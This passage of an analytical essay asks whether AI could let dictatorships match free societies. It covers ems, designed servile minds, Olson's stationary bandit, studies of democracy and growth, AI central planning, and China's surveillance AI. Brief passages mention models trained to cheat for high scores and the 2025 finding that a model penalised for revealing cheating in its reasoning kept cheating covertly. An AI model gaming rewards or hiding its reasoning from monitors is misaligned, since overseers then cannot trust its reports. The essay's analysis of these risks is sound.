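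Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) describes an economy of ems, which are computer emulations of particular people's brains that can be copied cheaply. Hanson expects ems to earn little more than it costs to run them and to spend most of their waking hours at work. Most would be copies of a few exceptionally productive people, and their economy might double every month or so. He thinks many would find their lives worth living. Legal slavery might make little difference to the working day of an em without savings, since even a free one would have to work to pay for the computer it ran on. It would make a difference to an em with savings, which could retire if it owned itself.

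### Copies that accept deletion

Cheap copying can also make it profitable to delete a worker after a single task. Hanson calls a copy made for a short task a spur. Suppose a company starts a rested, fully trained copy, which finishes the job in an hour. If the copy then insists on nine more hours of life for itself at the same speed, it costs ten times as much to run as one that accepts deletion.

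Carl Shulman argues in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) that such pressures would favour groups of related copies willing to sacrifice themselves for the group. Such a group could start every day with the same fresh workers, who would have no time to become tired or disloyal. It could try many ways of working on different copies and keep only the best. It would also spend little on guards and contracts, because its members would share the same aims. Shulman thinks these groups could help solve global coordination problems, but that their capability and unity could also make them more likely to override human values.

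A copy might not regard deletion as death if it expected others like it to carry on. It might compare the prospect to taking a drug that erases the memory of an afternoon. However, a copy made at noon has had thoughts by five o'clock that no other copy shares, and it may feel differently about the matter by then. Its consent is also weak evidence that deletion does it no harm. An owner could run a thousand candidate minds, reject all those that objected at five o'clock, and build the business on one that didn't. (For selection for hard-working minds, see *Whether competition between civilisations would remove oppression*.)

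### Minds built to want their work

An owner might avoid the problem of consent by designing a mind that loves its work. It would need no guards, would not try to leave and would not work carelessly out of fear. It could produce more than a slave, and more than a free worker who would sometimes rather do something else. We could tell from its high output that the design had worked, but not whether its owner respected it.

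In *The Ethics of Robot Servitude* (2007) and *Designing People to Serve* (2012), the philosopher Steve Petersen defends creating robots that want to serve. One example is a robot that is a person in every way that matters morally and wants above all to do laundry. Most people find laundry dull, but doing it gives this robot a good life. Petersen argues that its makers have not brainwashed it, because it had no earlier self whose plans they overrode. Humans didn't choose their basic desires either. Evolution made them want food and company, and nobody thinks they are slaves for enjoying these things. If the makers had wanted something other than a laundry robot, this particular robot would never have existed.

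The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza (2015) reject the idea that creators may do as they like with a being that owes its existence to them. In *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, they imagine a couple who have a child only on the understanding that they may kill him painlessly a few years later. The boy enjoys a short life he would not otherwise have had, but his parents still wrong him terribly. Schwitzgebel and Garza think that the makers of a digital person, like parents, would owe it more than they owe a stranger.

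In *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom* (2020), Schwitzgebel and Garza consider a conscious space probe designed to want to fly into the Sun for a small scientific gain. The probe dies happily, but they think its makers wronged it by giving it too low an opinion of its own worth. They argue that a mind with the moral standing of a human should have self-respect and the freedom to explore values other than those its makers gave it.

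Their objection is more convincing for the probe than for the laundry robot. The probe gives up its whole future for very little, while the robot can love its job without thinking itself less important than the people whose shirts it irons. Petersen is right that a desire is not suspect merely because someone designed it, but his argument supports the robot's work only while the robot wants to do it.

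Whether an owner respects a robot's choices depends on what the owner would do if the robot changed its mind. Suppose that after ten years it loses interest in laundry and takes up painting. One owner might let it leave, while another might delete the last month of its memory and put it back to work. During those ten years, nobody could have told the two owners apart by how much laundry their robots did. After that, the owner who let the robot leave has to pay for a new one.

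## Whether free societies outgrow dictatorships

A slave owner can profit from slavery even if it makes the rest of the country poorer, but a ruler who taxes the whole country shares in that loss. The economist Mancur Olson used this difference to explain why a selfish dictator might restrain himself, and why a democracy should take less than a dictator does. If Olson was right, free societies should tend to be richer, as the second step of the hopeful argument requires.

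### The bandit who settles down

Olson (1993), in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, traces the idea to his reading about Feng Yu-hsiang, a Chinese warlord of the 1920s. Feng taxed people heavily, but he used his army against roving bandits, and most of his subjects apparently preferred him to the bandits. A roving bandit takes everything he can carry, because the next gang will get whatever he leaves. People who expect this produce very little. A bandit who settles down and keeps other thieves out can collect more by taking only part of the harvest every year, since his subjects then have a reason to plant and build. Olson uses the term "encompassing interest" for the ruler's stake in what everyone produces.

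Suppose a country produces 100 when there is no tax, and 100(1 − t) when the tax rate is t. The ruler collects 100t(1 − t), which is 9 at a rate of 10 per cent, 25 at 50 per cent, and 9 at 90 per cent. A ruler who lives on taxes alone therefore sets the rate at 50 per cent.

Now suppose a group rules, and its members also earn a share s of the country's market income. The group receives the tax plus its share of what is left:

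100t(1 − t) + 100s(1 − t)².

This is highest at a rate of t = (1 − 2s) / (2 − 2s) if s is less than a half, and at a rate of zero otherwise.

| Rulers' share of market income | Tax rate they choose | Output | Rulers receive | Everyone else keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| A third | 25% | 75 | 37.5 | 37.5 |
| A half | 0% | 100 | 50 | 50 |

The equal split in each row results from the formula used. A small tax cut from 50 per cent costs the rulers almost no revenue but raises output, so rulers who earn part of that output gain. *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule* (McGuire and Olson, 1996) proves that a majority whose members earn market incomes always takes less from others than an autocrat would, and that a majority earning a large enough share of total income takes nothing.

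The ruler's stake also affects what he builds. A ruler who collects half of any extra output will pay 10 for a road only if it adds at least 20, so he turns down a road that would add 15, though the country would gain from it. A smaller stake makes this problem worse. Olson observes that a typical American lobby represents less than 1 per cent of the country's earning capacity. Such a lobby therefore has no reason to stop seeking favours until they cost society about a hundred times what it gains.

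This is probably the best theoretical argument that self-interest restrains the powerful, but it protects people only as producers. Olson himself compares the settled ruler to a rancher who waters and guards his cattle. A group that earns half of all income takes nothing from the rest, but it has no reason to give anything to someone who earns nothing. If AI systems ruled and earned 95 per cent of all income, they would set the tax at zero and everyone else would share the other 5 per cent. The model also fixes each side's share in advance, so it does not consider whether the rulers would simply seize the rest. And it assumes that output falls when people are taxed, which would stop being true if output no longer depended on people. (See *Why rulers have needed their people, and how AI changes that*.)

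### Long live the king

The restraint also depends on how long the ruler expects to last, as it did for the AI in Thompson's model. Suppose a mill is worth 100 and yields 8 a year in tax. Ignoring interest, a ruler who expects ten more years in power would collect only 80 in tax, so he gains more by seizing the mill. If he expects 20 more years, he would collect 160, so he gains more by leaving it alone. Olson thinks this is why subjects could sincerely wish their king a long life. It may also help explain why so many countries accepted hereditary rule, even though a king's son is rarely the most able candidate. A known heir makes a war over the succession less likely and gives the king a reason to care about what happens after his death.

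Thompson expects an ageless AI to be patient enough to tax instead of plundering. But Olson gives another reason why autocracies do badly, and a long life would not remove it. An autocrat may promise never to confiscate anything, but no judge can hold him to it, so people invest less. An AI ruler could reassure them if it could prove from its own code that it would keep its word, but nobody can prove this for present systems.

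Some rulers also want things other than revenue. The Marginal Revolution economics blog post *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006) objects that Olson treats the settled bandit as something like a profit-maximising business, and gives Stalin and Mao as counterexamples. Mao's Great Leap Forward led to a famine that killed tens of millions of people whose work he could have taxed. Olson partly anticipates the objection, saying that autocracy does the most harm through rulers' appetites for military power, prestige and territory, and that a large part of Soviet output went to satisfy them. But these appetites weaken the theory, because a ruler who wants an army more than income may accept a poorer country if it is more obedient.

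Under the theory, an autocrat has no reason to hand power to a broader group either. In the example, output would rise from 50 to 75 if a group that earned a third of the country's income took over, but the old ruler would lose his 25. Olson thinks democracy usually begins by accident, when several groups are too evenly matched for any of them to rule alone and live too mixed together to divide the territory. His main case is England after 1688, where the groups that had removed the king settled for a parliament, independent courts and a bill of rights to protect themselves from one another.

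### What happens to income after a country democratises

*Democracy Does Cause Growth* (Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known test, covering 175 countries between 1960 and 2010. It counts a country as democratic only if several sources agree, which gives 122 moves to democracy and 71 moves away from it. Income per person averaged $8,149 in the democracies and $2,074 elsewhere, but the two groups differed in many other ways. Following each country over time removes some of these differences, but countries tend to democratise just after a slump, so the growth that follows could be an ordinary recovery.

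Acemoglu and colleagues tried three ways around this problem. The first predicted a country's income from its income in the previous four years, its permanent characteristics and worldwide events, then measured how much democracy added. The estimated long-run gain was 21 per cent. The second compared countries that democratised with countries that had similar recent incomes but did not democratise, and estimated a gain of 20 to 25 per cent. The third used the fact that democracy tends to spread through a region in waves, which depend less on any one country's economic prospects. It estimated a gain of about 25 per cent after 25 years.

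A gain of 20 per cent over 25 years adds about 0.7 percentage points a year to growth and would raise an income of $2,074 to about $2,490. Marginal Revolution's *Is Democracy Doomed?* (2019) notes that this increase explains hardly any of the fourfold income gap between democracies and other countries.

The way the gains arose does not match the tax example very well. After democratising, countries collected a larger share of income in tax. More children went to school, fewer died, and there were signs of higher investment and less unrest. Higher taxes that pay for schools and clinics do not contradict Olson, whose autocrat taxes for his own benefit, but they suggest that democracies grow more by spending on their people than by leaving them alone.

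Most later studies find a positive effect, but their estimates of its size vary. Six estimates in *Mastering Panel 'Metrics* (2019) range from 16 to 26 per cent. In a comment also called *Democracy Does Cause Growth*, the economist Markus Eberhardt showed that the original results were sensitive to leaving out a small number of observations. In *Democracy, growth, heterogeneity, and robustness*, he let the effect differ from country to country and found an average of about 10 per cent.

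Pesaran and Smith (2026), in *The Output Convergence Debate Revisited*, question the first method's assumption that all countries have the same long-run growth rate because technical progress lifts them all equally. When they dropped this assumption and re-estimated the effect for the 148 countries with enough years of data, the long-run gain fell to between 4 and 6 per cent and was at best marginally statistically significant.

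The long-run estimate fell because the two sides disagree about how long the gains from democracy keep building up. They roughly agree on the immediate gain, which is a little under 1 per cent of income. The long-run gain is the immediate gain divided by the share of the remaining gap to its long-run income that an economy closes each year. Acemoglu and colleagues estimate that share at 3.7 per cent, and 0.787 / 0.037 is about 21. Pesaran and Smith's first estimate of it is 16.4 per cent, and 0.947 / 0.164 is about 5.8. The margin of error on the 5.8 runs from about −1 to 13, which includes no effect but not the original 21.

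Pesaran and Smith also found that countries with weaker protection against expropriation (the seizure of property without payment) had lower output after allowing for their capital. Protection against expropriation is a closer measure of respect than one based on elections. The link was statistically significant, but it comes from comparing countries, so some other difference between them could account for it.

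Democracy's growth advantage may have reversed in this century. *Curse of Democracy* (2021) reports that democracy slowed growth between 2001 and 2020 by reducing investment and trade. A later version, *Democracy and Growth in the 21st Century* (Narita 2025), attributes this to democracies that turned to populism and protectionism. Those two decades may be unusual, since they include China's boom and a financial crisis that started in rich democracies, but they still make it hard to treat democracy's advantage as a general law.

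Official figures could mislead in the other direction, since dictators have more freedom to invent them. The economist Luis Martínez compared reported growth with satellite measurements of countries' brightness at night. The same increase in light went with more reported growth in autocracies than in democracies, which suggests that autocracies exaggerate. Studies that rely on official figures may therefore understate democracy's contribution to growth. But exaggeration does not account for Narita's result, because he finds that democracies also fell behind in night-time light.

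### The trouble with half-free countries

Most of the evidence that democracy raises income comes from studies that divide countries into democracies and non-democracies. *The Political U* (Campos, Coricelli and Frigerio, 2026) split the non-democracies into full autocracies and hybrid regimes, which hold elections but are only partly democratic. It followed about 170 countries from 1960 to 2024 and found that hybrid regimes had about 20 per cent lower income per person than either democracies or autocracies. If this is right, much of the gain that earlier studies attributed to democracy may come from not being a hybrid regime. Hybrid regimes were also more than a brief transition, lasting almost 15 years on average, compared with 17 for autocracies and 23 for democracies.

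Olson's theory can explain why the middle might be worst. Suppose two rival factions tax the same people, and output is 100 minus the sum of their tax rates, in percent. Each faction bears only part of the loss its tax causes, so both set a rate of a third. Output falls to 33, each faction collects 11, and the people keep 11. A single autocrat would collect 25 and leave the people 25.

In a world with several powerful AI systems, people might be worse off if all the systems could take from the same population than if one system ruled alone. Rivalry would help if each system had its own territory and people could move between territories, as it did in Thompson's second case. The number of systems therefore matters less than whether they compete to attract people or to take from them.

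Park argues in *Does Democracy Enhance Economic Growth* that earlier studies credited democratic institutions with gains that may come from international politics, because democracies can receive favourable treatment from abroad. For example, a country that democratised to join the European Union also gained access to a huge market. Such gains depend on rich democracies rewarding countries that join them, and no such democracies would exist under a world dictatorship.

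### Catching up with the leaders

The Soviet Union, China, South Korea and Taiwan all grew very fast under dictatorships. Each began far behind the richest economies and could adopt machines and methods already invented elsewhere. If incomes in the leading countries grow by 2 per cent a year, a dictatorship that starts with a tenth of their income and grows by 8 per cent will catch up in about 40 years. After that it has nobody to copy, so it must invent things for itself or slow down to the pace of the countries that do.

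The Soviet Union industrialised rapidly after 1928 by moving peasants into factories and investing heavily, often with foreign designs. Ford, for example, helped it build a car plant at Gorky. The state paid for this partly by seizing grain, and millions starved in 1932 and 1933. By the 1970s there were few peasants left to move and each extra machine added less, so growth slowed sharply while income per person was still only about a third of the American level. Planners' lack of information made the slowdown worse (see *Whether AI would let a central authority plan and innovate*). But the country reached the technological frontier in fields that its rulers cared about enough, and in 1957 it launched the first satellite.

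South Korea and Taiwan got much further. Generals ruled South Korea for most of the period from 1961 to 1987, and Taiwan was under martial law until 1987. Both governments spread schooling, redistributed farmland and pushed firms to export, so the firms had to satisfy foreign customers. Both also had dangerous neighbours, so their rulers needed a strong economy to survive. The two countries then became democracies and kept growing until they were among the world's leading makers of computer chips. Supporters of dictatorship and supporters of democracy can both cite them, because they grew under both systems. North Korea, which had the same culture as South Korea and a similar starting point, shows that dictatorship alone was not enough to produce the growth.

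China is the hardest case for Olson's theory. He wrote in 1993 that fast growth under a dictatorship "lasts only for the ruling span of one or two dictators". China's economy has kept growing since 1978 under Deng Xiaoping and three later leaders, and income per person has risen more than tenfold. The growth began when the government let families farm their own plots and keep or sell what they grew beyond a quota, and it later allowed private firms and foreign investment. Growth therefore came with much more economic freedom, but the Communist Party kept its political monopoly. Olson believed that secure property and lasting democracy needed the same courts and rights. China's record suggests that a ruling party can make property secure enough for decades of growth while still imprisoning its critics.

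China's income per person is still well below half of America's, so it is still catching up, although its firms already lead in batteries and solar panels. If free societies have an advantage that grows near the frontier, it may not have appeared yet. One reason to expect such an advantage is that new ideas often threaten people in power, and a dictator can protect those people. Olson noted that all the countries that had reached the highest level of development and performed well for generations were stable democracies. Singapore, a small exception, has since become one of the richest places in the world under a single dominant party.

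The statistical evidence that democracies are better at inventing things is weak. If they were much better, democracy should add more to growth in rich countries and should raise productivity, the amount that a country produces from the same labour and capital. Acemoglu and colleagues found that democracy's effect did not depend on how rich a country was, and they found no evidence that it worked through productivity. This is not a strong test, since few countries near the technological frontier changed regime in the 50 years they studied. An oppressive machine civilisation with no rivals would always be at the frontier, so dictatorships that caught up by copying are a poor guide to how fast it would grow.

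Averages also hide how much dictatorships differ. The economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken studied how economic growth changed when leaders died in office from natural causes or accidents, since the timing of such deaths has little to do with the economy. Growth tended to change after an autocrat died, but they found much less sign of this in democracies. China's reforms, for example, started only two years after Mao died. Over a century with many dictatorships, good and bad rulers partly cancel out in the average, but a world under one ruler who never died would be stuck with whichever kind it got.

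### Whether the richer society wins

Even if the highest estimates are right and democracy raises income by 20 to 25 per cent, that is not enough to support the hopeful argument that free societies will prevail by growing more. In the main estimates, democracy raises the level of income once, not the long-run growth rate. After a few decades, a free society is a fifth richer than it would have been, and from then on it grows at the same rate as a dictatorship. A dictatorship whose economy started 50 per cent larger would still be 25 per cent larger.

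If the extra 0.7 points of growth a year were permanent, the free society's economy would double relative to the dictatorship's about every 95 years, and in a long-lived civilisation that advantage would eventually be decisive. Acemoglu and colleagues estimated a version with a permanent effect on growth as a check on their method. But their tests rejected the assumption behind it, and 50 years of data could hardly establish an advantage that lasts for centuries.

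A small advantage might still decide a close contest. Olson cites a finding that democracies have been about twice as likely as dictatorships to win their wars, and notes that investors move their money out of dictatorships and into stable democracies. Both advantages require a free society strong enough to fight or safe enough to invest in.

Schooling and health care were one of the main ways democracies outgrew other countries, because educated and healthy people produce more. A government whose work is done by AI systems would gain much less from schools, so this advantage could disappear even if the estimates are correct for the past. The studies also provide little evidence about people excluded from political power. By measures like theirs, the United States was a democracy in 1960, when southern states stopped most of their Black citizens from voting.

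A dictatorship can also survive without keeping up economically. Most of the dictatorships in the data were authoritarian, not totalitarian. Many rulers would gladly accept a penalty of 5 or even 20 per cent to stay in power, and North Korea's have accepted a far larger one. The country has been much poorer than South Korea for about half a century, yet the same family has ruled it since 1948.

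## Whether AI would let a central authority plan and innovate

North Korea's rulers run most of the economy by central command, and bad planning is one reason the country is so poor. If AI made central planning work well, an oppressive ruler could keep control and still have a growing economy. The second step of the hopeful argument would then fail, because societies that leave people free to deal with one another would no longer have an advantage in growth.

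### Prices and local knowledge

Economists have argued since 1920 about whether a planned economy can use its resources sensibly. The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises started this "socialist calculation debate". *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (2026) summarises his argument that common ownership of factories and materials would eliminate the market prices planners need to compare ways of producing something. Suppose one design for a bridge takes 100 tonnes of steel and 20 worker-years, while another takes 60 tonnes and 50 worker-years. Where firms buy steel and hire labour, an engineer can add up the cost of each design. A state that owns all the steel never buys or sells it, so steel has no market price and the engineer can't tell whether the extra 40 tonnes would be worth more elsewhere than the 30 worker-years they save.

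The Polish economist Oskar Lange replied in the 1930s that a planning board could find the right prices by trial and error. It would start with any set of prices, then raise them for goods in short supply and lower them for goods that piled up. In an essay published in 1967, after his death, he argued that planners could often skip the trial and error by putting the equations for supply and demand on a computer, which would solve them in less than a second. He described the market as a slow, pre-electronic computing device, and a clumsy one, since its prices swing and make some people poorer along the way.

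Lange was too optimistic about the computers of his day. Solving 2,000 linear equations by the ordinary method takes about 5 billion arithmetic operations, or an hour and a half on a machine that does a million a second. The fastest supercomputers now do more than a billion billion a second, enough to solve 10 million equations in about 11 minutes. *Open Loop In Natura Economic Planning* (2020), which favours planning, reports that even opponents of planning now accept that computation should not be an obstacle. It still treats as valid the objection that the planner would not know what to compute.

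*The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945) made that objection famous. Hayek argued that nobody has all the facts a plan would need. A shipper knows which vessel will sail half empty next week, and a manager knows which machine is standing idle. These facts change daily, and they disappear when officials compile statistics, because statisticians have to group together things that differ in place and quality. Hayek concluded that planners must leave such decisions to the "man on the spot", who learns what he needs to know about everywhere else from prices. If a tin mine closes, tin becomes more expensive, and thousands of firms use less of it without knowing why the price rose.

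Hayek's argument against central planning depends on how much a central authority can find out, and AI could change that. He did not claim that a single mind with all the facts would be unable to plan.

### The meat of Ryazan

In 1962 the Soviet computer scientist Victor Glushkov proposed a nationwide computer network to run the economy. According to Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning*, Soviet planners blamed their problems on slow processing, and Glushkov's plan worried Washington enough for the CIA to set up a task force. But a failure in 1959 had nothing to do with slow processing.

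In 1959, after the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had promised to overtake the United States in meat production, Alexei Larionov, the Communist Party chief in the Ryazan region, pledged to triple the region's deliveries to the state in one year, from about 50,000 to 150,000 tonnes. He reported success in December and received one of the country's highest honours. To reach the figure, his officials had slaughtered dairy cows and breeding stock, taken families' own animals, and bought meat in other regions to deliver as their own. In 1960 the region delivered about 30,000 tonnes, and Larionov killed himself.

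Planners in Moscow needed to know how many cows were left, and the official who could have told them would have ruined himself by doing so. They didn't need a computer to calculate that 150,000 was three times 50,000. Faster machines would only have let them plan sooner for meat that would not exist.

Other Soviet failures came from a lack of computing power. Gosplan, the state planning agency, balanced supply and demand for about 2,000 product groups in an economy that made millions of different products, so a factory might get the right tonnage of steel in the wrong sizes. Computers help with this, but Cockshott and Cottrell, two leading advocates of computerised planning, wrote in 1993 that planners also need "the right measures and incentives" for people to report accurately (quoted in Boettke 2023).

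### Why rulers hear good news

The economist Timur Kuran calls it "preference falsification" when people publicly express a safe opinion instead of their own. This deceives other subjects as well as the ruler. Suppose ten people all want the regime gone. The first will protest alone, the second will join if one other person is protesting, the third if two are, and so on. All ten end up in the street. If the second person becomes slightly more timid and waits for two others, only the first ever protests. The ten are almost as angry as before, but the ruler sees a single protester. Kuran used this reasoning to explain why the collapse of communism in eastern Europe in 1989 surprised nearly everyone, including its participants.

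The political economist Ronald Wintrobe called the resulting problem the dictator's dilemma. The more a ruler can punish people, the more support they show him and the less he learns from it. Wintrobe thought that rulers deal with this partly by overpaying their supporters, who then have something to lose if the regime falls. But an overpaid official also has more to lose by bringing bad news.

Fear also affects whom a ruler appoints. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* sets out a model in which repression makes a ruler safer now but gives him more to lose if he later falls. He therefore chooses subordinates more for loyalty and less for competence, which makes serious mistakes more likely. In the model, even a rational dictator can lose access to accurate information.

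An AI adviser could in principle be both loyal and competent, so a ruler would not have to choose between the two. But he would have to be sure of its loyalty, because a highly competent adviser with hidden aims would be more dangerous to him than any general.

### What AI could do for a planner

*AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) gives the main argument that AI weakens Hayek's case. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think powerful AI will record local knowledge that was previously tacit, meaning hard to put into words, and will let a central office process far more information. For example, a sawmill foreman can hear that a blade is going dull, and a system trained on a year of the saw's sound may learn to detect it too. In their model, as Goldfarb describes it in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, headquarters then has the foreman's knowledge and doesn't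 need to let him decide. The model predicts larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig find early evidence largely consistent with this, and warn that political power may also become more concentrated.

The economist Daron Acemoglu is less sure that AI can collect all the knowledge Hayek had in mind. In a column also published in Khaleej Times as *Would AI-Enabled Communism Work?*, Acemoglu (2023) suggests that even an all-powerful language model might miss knowledge that cannot be captured in statistics. But he adds that markets may stop spreading information widely if a few companies control the AI that most people rely on.

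Sensors would expose some lies. A planner with good satellite pictures could count Ryazan's cattle and discover the fraud within weeks. Output that people could produce but don't is harder to detect. A manager whose factory could make 120 tractors may say that 100 is the limit, to keep next year's target low, and satellites can't detect the 20 tractors that were never built. The planner could compare the factory with similar ones, but their managers all have the same reason to understate what they can make.

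Replacing the managers with AI systems would not necessarily help. If their owner rewards them for high reported output, they have the same incentive Larionov had, and Christiano worries that present training teaches models to cheat for high scores. People would also still decide the planner's goals. A working paper by Gmeiner concludes that AI makes socialism less a problem of calculation than one of public choice, which concerns the self-interest of those who run the system.

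The economy might also become harder to plan as planners get better tools, because workshops would get them too. Even if a planner could track a million times as much as Gosplan did, workshops with similar AI could redesign their products daily and renegotiate their contracts hourly. A planner with a tenth of society's computing power cannot reproduce all the computation done with the other nine-tenths. Lange conceded that some economic processes might be too complex for any computer, and that planners would then have to fall back on the market.

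This objection is weaker against a totalitarian planner, who can forbid complexity. Planning is easier for a state that allows three kinds of shoe than for one that allows 30,000, though its people have worse shoes. A planner also doesn't have to predict every detail, just as an engineer can control the pressure in a boiler without knowing where each molecule is.

A central AI could also put a copy of itself in every workshop. Each copy would notice idle machines and dull blades, make its own decisions, and trade with the other copies at internal accounting prices. Hayek argued that even a single mind would need numbers like these to compare scarce resources. Decisions could be as decentralised as in a market, even though one owner held everything. Human rulers have never managed this, because local managers have their own careers and families to look after. If the copies shared one set of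 aims, they would have no reason to lie to the centre.

Hayek's argument shows that the person or system on the spot should decide, which gives people some freedom only while the local knowledge is in their heads. The plan with copies has a different weakness, because after a year in different workshops the copies would have learned different things, and each might start to favour its own workshop. If they did, the centre would again face the kind of problem it had with Larionov.

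### Errors that censorship builds in

AI also has to learn from the data a society produces, and frightened people produce misleading data. In *Spirals of Delusion* (2022), the political scientists Farrell, Newman and Wallace argued that AI could undermine autocracies by feeding their own ideology back to them instead of improving their understanding of the world.

Suppose 40 per cent of a city's people want the governor gone, but only 5 per cent ever say so. A system that learns from what people say will estimate discontent at about 5 per cent. Its margin of error is about 1.4 percentage points with answers from 1,000 people and 0.04 points with answers from a million, so more data makes the ruler more confident in the wrong number. If he then decides the city is contented enough to bear a new tax, people will hide their extra anger in the same way, and next year's estimate will be even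 less accurate.

AI systems in democracies also learn from biased data, but Farrell and colleagues argue that citizens there can see some of the harm, protest and get it corrected. They think that autocracies are probably at least as prone to bias, but that much of it stays hidden, especially from the people at the top.

A ruler could avoid some of these errors by watching what people do when lying would hurt them. For example, they may praise the currency but move their savings into gold. He could also keep a private model that his staff had trained on uncensored foreign material, though a world dictatorship would have no foreign press to supply it. In either case he would have to tolerate unwelcome answers. If he rewards the system for answers that please him, the next version's answers may be as flattering as his officials' reports were.

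An owner of digital minds could inspect their thoughts directly, but inspection may stop working once he punishes what he finds. OpenAI researchers reported in 2025 that when they penalised a model for writing about cheating in its reasoning, it could learn to keep cheating without mentioning it. A ruler who wanted to know what his digital subjects really thought might have to read disloyal thoughts without acting on them.

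### What China gained from facial recognition

In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) studied whether repression can speed up invention. They combined 9,267 news-based records of protests, public demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 with almost 3 million government contracts and the software registrations of 7,837 facial-recognition companies. In about 28,000 of the contracts, police and other security agencies bought from these companies.

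Local unrest led security agencies to buy more facial-recognition AI. When unrest in an area rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much something typically varies), purchases rose by 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. A third factor, such as a local boom, might have caused both, so Beraja and colleagues repeated the analysis using only the unrest they could predict from thunder, rain and other weather on days when there was unrest elsewhere in China. The effect was larger, at about 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations. The agencies also bought more cameras, and police forces that had bought AI later hired fewer officers and gave more of their recruits desk jobs.

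Beraja and colleagues tested whether weather that usually goes with unrest led to less unrest in places that already had more security AI. They used weather because police buy the technology where they expect trouble, which would distort a direct comparison of places with more and less of it. An increase of one standard deviation in the stock of security AI cut the effect of such weather by about a quarter. Larger stocks of AI and cameras together cut it by about half. AI that hospitals, schools and other public bodies had bought made no clear difference, which suggests that the effect did not come from modern local government in general.

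This is the less certain half of the study. In two of the four versions of the estimate for AI alone, the result is significant only at the 10 per cent level, a weaker standard than economists usually want. The records also leave out any unrest that no news outlet reported, although Beraja and colleagues argue that Chinese censors have generally not targeted news of local unrest. (For surveillance as a way of staying in power, see *What has ended oppressive regimes, and what AI would remove*.)

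The contracts also seem to have made the companies more inventive. Within two years of its first security contract from an area with above-average unrest, a company had produced about 10 more software products than expected, or 49 per cent more. About five of these were for commercial customers. Beraja and colleagues think the companies gained income and access to government data, and could use what they learned from that data in other products. The companies also became about three times as likely to start exporting, though from a very low base.

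Companies with political connections might have done well anyway, so Beraja and colleagues compared the security contractors with companies whose first contract came from a different kind of public body in an area with as much unrest. The security contractors still produced almost ten more products. The difference fell to about four, and was no longer statistically significant, once the comparison allowed for the size of the company and the contract. It remained significant in the version that used weather to predict unrest. Companies without contracts did not appear to suffer.

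The study shows that a repressive government can speed up a technology it wants for repression. Beraja and colleagues describe the new products as mostly small inventions, and they could not tell whether facial recognition drew talent away from other fields. They do not claim that China's stability rests mainly on AI. The facial recognition companies competed with one another and could build on research published by scientists in freer countries, while a world dictatorship would have to produce that research itself.

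### Whether invention needs dissent

Beraja and colleagues mention Soviet aerospace and the chemical industry of imperial Germany as earlier cases in which an undemocratic state funded invention and gained power from it. Soviet police arrested the aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev in 1937, and he designed a successful bomber while working under guard with other prisoners, including Sergei Korolev, who later led the team that launched the first satellite. People can evidently invent without freedom when the state wants the result and a test flight shows whether the design works.

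In Soviet biology, by contrast, Stalin supported Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected genetics and promised quick improvements in crops. Nikolai Vavilov, the country's leading plant geneticist, died in prison in 1943, and from 1948 the state suppressed genetics for well over a decade. Geneticists could not say that Lysenko was wrong, even though engineers could tell their superiors that a wing was too weak. Science needs people who are free to disagree about the science, and a ruler may allow this in one field and forbid it in another.

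New products need another kind of disagreement, because an entrepreneur often backs an idea that most experts reject, using money from the few people who believe in it. Martinelli (2024), in *An Agent Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning*, argues that central planning eliminates entrepreneurs and that neither AI nor careful planning can recreate them. He may be wrong that they can't be recreated. A planner could give each of a thousand AI systems a budget, let them bet on different ideas and give more money to those that succeed. But the planner would have to let them spend on ideas it thought foolish, and it could still cancel any project it found threatening.

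An oppressive ruler might keep AI researchers in a sealed data centre, let them argue about anything except politics, and release only the results that suited him. The researchers would need to think differently from one another. If each of 100 independent researchers has a 1 per cent chance of solving a problem, the chance that at least one solves it is about 63 per cent (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). If the 100 are copies that think alike, the chance stays at 1 per cent. He could vary their training and methods, but the more they differ, the more likely one of them is to reach a conclusion he dislikes.

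Andrei Sakharov helped to design the Soviet Union's hydrogen bomb, worked out how many people radioactive fallout from nuclear tests would harm, and later became the country's best-known dissident. The state exiled him to Gorky in 1980. If he had been a digital mind, the state could have restored a copy saved before he began to worry about fallout. But it would have lost everything he had discovered since then, and the copy might have done the same calculation again.

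The ruler would also have to choose which problems to work on and which answers to use. Present AI systems give little evidence about this, since the tasks that Claude leads at Anthropic start from a person's instruction. Rulers have often resisted inventions that could weaken them. Those with foreign rivals risked losing a war or leaving their subjects visibly poorer than people in neighbouring countries. A world dictator would have no foreign rivals, so he could suppress an invention without either risk, and his subjects might never learn that it existed.

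## Why rulers have needed their people, and how AI changes that

A world dictator would have no foreign rivals, but like every ruler so far, he would still have to deal with his people. Workers produce what he taxes, soldiers fight for him and officials carry out his orders. Each group can refuse, which gives it bargaining power. Dean Ball argues in *These Parchment Barriers* that the modern state grew out of such bargains. Ball leads a team at OpenAI, though he writes that the views are his own. He thinks AI could let a state draw its revenue from data centres, use force without willing soldiers and automate most of its bureaucracy. The people would then have little to bargain with.

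A failed coup in Germany in 1920 shows how much people can achieve by refusing to cooperate. In March, right-wing troops marched into Berlin and installed a nationalist politician, Wolfgang Kapp, as chancellor. The army's leaders refused to fire on them, and the elected government fled. But the central bank refused to pay Kapp any money, most senior officials ignored him, and a general strike shut off much of Berlin's water, electricity and transport. He gave up after less than five days.

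Rulers sometimes mistreat the people they need. Stalin needed grain from peasants, so he sent men to seize it. The political scientist Agustina Paglayan has found that many governments expanded primary schooling after internal conflicts, largely to teach obedience. Olson's settled bandit had a reason to keep his subjects alive and working, but people usually get more than that only if they can refuse as a group to cooperate.

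### How the threat of revolt won people the vote

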